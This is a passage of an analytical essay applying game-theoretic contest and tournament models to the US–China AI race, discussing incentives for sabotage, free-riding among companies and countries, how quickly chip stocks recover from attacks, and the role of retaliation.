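The result that players hold back to avoid taking an early lead needs at least three players. With only two countries, neither can choose whom to attack or rely on a third to do it, so the result gives little reason to expect either government to slow down. There are several American AI companies, but they have not held back. They may think they can get too far ahead for anyone to pull them back, and they earn money from good models long before the contest ends.

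In a two-player all-pay auction, the front-runner gains from any sabotage that works, while the challenger gains only if the sabotage lets it overtake the front-runner. This may help explain why the United States has used gradual restrictions, while discussions of sabotage by China often involve crippling a whole project. But a crippling attack is also the most likely to bring retaliation.

In these models, a player's strength depends on how much it has at stake as well as on its ability. A challenger that fears domination could therefore work and fight much harder than we would predict from its chips or test scores. It might also have little to lose inside the contest, since the weaker player in an all-pay auction has an expected payoff of zero. In that case, only punishment outside the contest, such as a military response, would deter it.

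The value of coming second also matters in the elimination tournament. In the main example, the favourite stopped sabotaging the runner-up once each finalist received a payment worth more than about 8% of the prize. A country that came second in AI might still gain better medicine, faster growth and a stronger army. If both governments expect this, they have little reason for early sabotage under the model. If they expect the winner to take everything, the original result applies more closely, which fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on decisive and lasting advantages.

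Free-riding affects companies more than governments. Suppose two American companies that value the prize at 4 and 3 meet in one semi-final, while two Chinese companies that value it at 2 and 1 meet in the other. Neither American company gains by helping the weaker Chinese one, because the prospect of an easier final makes both fight harder to reach it. But if the weaker Chinese company always won its semi-final, the chance that an American company won the prize would rise from 79% to 86%. A government that wanted any American company to win would therefore have a reason to help the weaker Chinese company, even though neither American company would. This may be one reason the US government restricts chips while Nvidia tries to sell them.

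Other countries can free-ride too. A Chinese attack on American data centres would help any other country that feared American dominance, while China bore the risk of war. The United States would face the same problem if it attacked China. Countries can share the burden more easily when the measures are mild, as the Netherlands and Japan did by restricting exports of chip-making tools.

Most of the tournament models assume that harm lasts long enough to affect the result, but the harm from an attack on data centres might not. Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys half of them but leaves production untouched. The country would regain its original stock in about seven months. By the time its stock reached four times the original level, it would be only about two months behind schedule. Damage to chip factories would last longer, because it would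 reduce supply in every later year.

A two-month delay would matter little in a contest that lasts for decades, but it could decide a race in which the leaders are a few months apart and the first breakthrough determines the winner. In the three-player contest, front-runners attacked the player just behind them only because that player could not recover before the end. A state would therefore gain most from attacking shortly before it expected the decisive advance, when the victim had no time to rebuild. This again points to a late attack, unless the state expects to miss that moment.

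Retaliation is the largest difference between the models and the AI rivalry. A player knocked out of Amegashie and Runkel's tournament has no further moves, but a country with damaged data centres still has its armed forces and can restrict its exports. China has already responded to chip controls by restricting mineral exports. The possibility of retaliation gives the front-runner a reason to prefer measures that it can tighten gradually and reverse, which it already has. The challenger has fewer such measures, so it is more likely to take no open action or, if it becomes convinced that it is about to lose for good, to consider a much more dangerous attack.
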